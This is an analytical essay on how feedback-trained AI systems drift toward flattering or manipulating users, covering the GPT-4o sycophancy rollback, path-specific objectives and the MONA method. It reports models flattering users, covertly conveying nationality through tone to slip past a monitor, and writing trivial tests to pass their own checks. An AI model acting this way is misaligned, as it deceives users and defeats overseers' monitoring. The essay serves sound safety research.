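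In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting flattery. A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the company's testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the checks before release did not include a specific test for flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

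The model could come to flatter users without anyone planning it. Training made flattering answers more likely because people rated them well, and the model that gave them then did better in tests. The withdrawal, unlike Google's and Meta's decisions to show people fewer advertisements and notifications, is good evidence that the result went against the company's intentions. But the episode doesn't show that users' preferences changed, since people who already enjoyed flattery would have given the same ratings.

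Language models can also learn more elaborate methods than flattery. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with more doubt, then used that difference to decide.

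Using tone covertly clearly helped the model's score, but the covertness may have had nothing to do with the monitor, even though it looks like a plan to evade it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality scored higher, and the model still used tone instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality and that this shaped what it learned.

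### Whether a capable planner would do what people meant

Some philosophers expect the problem to shrink as systems become more capable, because a machine clever enough to change everyone's tastes should also be clever enough to work out that nobody wanted this. Petersen (2016) argues for this view in *Superintelligence as superethical*, largely from claims that Bostrom himself accepts.

Petersen begins by observing that even "maximise paperclips" leaves many questions open, such as whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Programmers could never settle all such questions in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what the goal is. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

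Petersen then turns to Bostrom's claim that an intelligent agent has reason to ensure that its future selves keep its present goals. Software can be copied and altered so easily that the line between a future self and a successor would blur. Petersen adds that the same connection extends back to predecessors. The machine would regard its designers as predecessors pursuing the same goal, so it would consult their purposes when working out its own. It would conclude that they wanted paperclips that people could use. Since the designers' goals are connected to other people's, it would eventually take everyone's goals into account.

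Bostrom's reply, in effect, is that a machine can know what its programmers meant and still serve only the goal it has. The backward step in Petersen's argument is the most vulnerable to this reply. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then help achieve them. It has no comparable reason to adopt its predecessors' goals unless it already cares about what they wanted.

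Petersen's argument is more persuasive when the goal is incomplete, because the machine then needs some way to fill it in, and its designers' purposes are an obvious guide. But he makes an exception for goals simple enough that a machine need not learn them, and a count of clicks is about as simple as a goal can be. A log records whether each click happened, so a planner can interpret the goal without considering what the company wanted. Petersen's reasoning therefore offers little reassurance about a planner trained on the scores that recommenders use. Even for superintelligence in general, he puts the chance that it would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent.

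An assistant that people ask to be helpful is closer to the case Petersen has in mind, since "helpful" leaves a lot unspecified. Here the feedback experiments support Bostrom. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues used began by giving almost entirely harmless advice in most settings, which suggests that it could already distinguish helping someone from pleasing them. A few rounds of training on ratings still changed its behaviour. However, the experiment tests Petersen's claim only indirectly, because his claim is about a superintelligence looking for the most coherent version of its goals, and the chatbot had only eight billion parameters.

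### Removing the incentive to change people

If developers can't rely on understanding, they could try to remove what a system gains from changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes doing this for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that, like political beliefs, is easy to manipulate and has no easily defined good outcome. Engineers train the system on the part of its reward that doesn't depend on its having changed the delicate thing. They calculate what the reward would have been if people's tastes had stayed fixed, or had developed as they would under some trusted policy.

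The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent trained on the new objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path, so it responds to changes in the delicate thing without having an incentive to cause them.

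With items A and B, a long-run learner whose objective treated tastes as fixed at their current values would make the same choices as the one-step ranker. It would choose A at the start, but B if chance showings had already raised B's click chance to 0.55. It could still plan for effects that don't involve tastes, such as whether the service is good enough for people to return.

The paper tests the idea in the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues built. The new objective reduced the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It had little effect on changes in the mix of users, which the experimenters chose not to treat as delicate because they considered it legitimate to win loyalty by serving people well. But a good deal of drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see.

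The method stops the system from using drift as a means, but drift can still occur as a by-product. By the paper's own account, the method makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm, and the simulated feed doesn't meet this condition. The method also needs a model of how tastes would have developed under other recommendations. For effects that span several steps, experiments can't provide that model without further assumptions.

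Farquhar and colleagues instead shorten the horizon over which the system optimises. Their method, MONA, rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action leads to. A system trained this way can still take good first steps in a long plan, but only if the overseer can recognise the plan's value in advance.

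"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that training with MONA gives a system no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. The proof uses the same kind of diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for recommenders. In the loan experiment, a model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led to correct but trivial tests, which poor programs could pass. Training with MONA led to lower measured scores but better programs.

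The method doesn't prevent single actions that earn a high reward for a bad reason, such as flattery, the example Farquhar and colleagues give. Most of what Williams and colleagues found in the therapy setting would still occur. The system still has an incentive to impress the overseer, and it may perform worse because it can't learn good strategies that no overseer would recognise. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

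### Whether selection can bring the incentive back

Both remedies change what a system learns from, so they protect users much less if someone then chooses among the trained systems by their long-run results.

Suppose a company trains two one-step rankers, which give no weight to the future. They are identical except that the second starts with three guaranteed showings of the new item, B. In the two-item feed, the first always shows A, while the second keeps showing B after the trials. Over twenty showings per user, the first collects 11.45 clicks and the second 15.25, so an A/B test selects the second. If users' tastes had stayed fixed, the second would have returned to A after the trials and lost, by 9.70 clicks to 10.00. The test therefore selects a ranker because it changes users' tastes, even though the company trained both rankers to ignore the future. Krueger and colleagues' outer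 loop had a similar effect on short-sighted learners.

A path-specific objective can prevent this if it is also used for selection. It did so in the simulated news feed, because the experimenters applied it to the score that decided which networks to copy. A company testing on real people counts their actual clicks, including those caused by changed tastes, which it can't reliably subtract. If the company corrects only the training score, an ordinary long test will still reward drift.

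MONA can lose its effect even earlier, through the overseer's judgement. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced that judgement with a forecast. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to the copy. Although training optimised only one step ahead, the approval contained information about real outcomes. Some recommenders use similar scores. The podcast system makes one choice at a time, but it ranks items partly by how strong a listening habit it predicts they will create, so the score depends on predicted future behaviour.

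Farquhar and colleagues' rule that approval must not depend on real consequences would also have to apply to the choice between versions. Staff would then have to judge a new assistant or ranker by examining what it does, without waiting to see whether people use it more after a month, and would give up much of what A/B tests are for. They could still compare versions on a new sample of users each day, as Google did with advertisements, but that would reward anything that wins people over within a day, including flattery.
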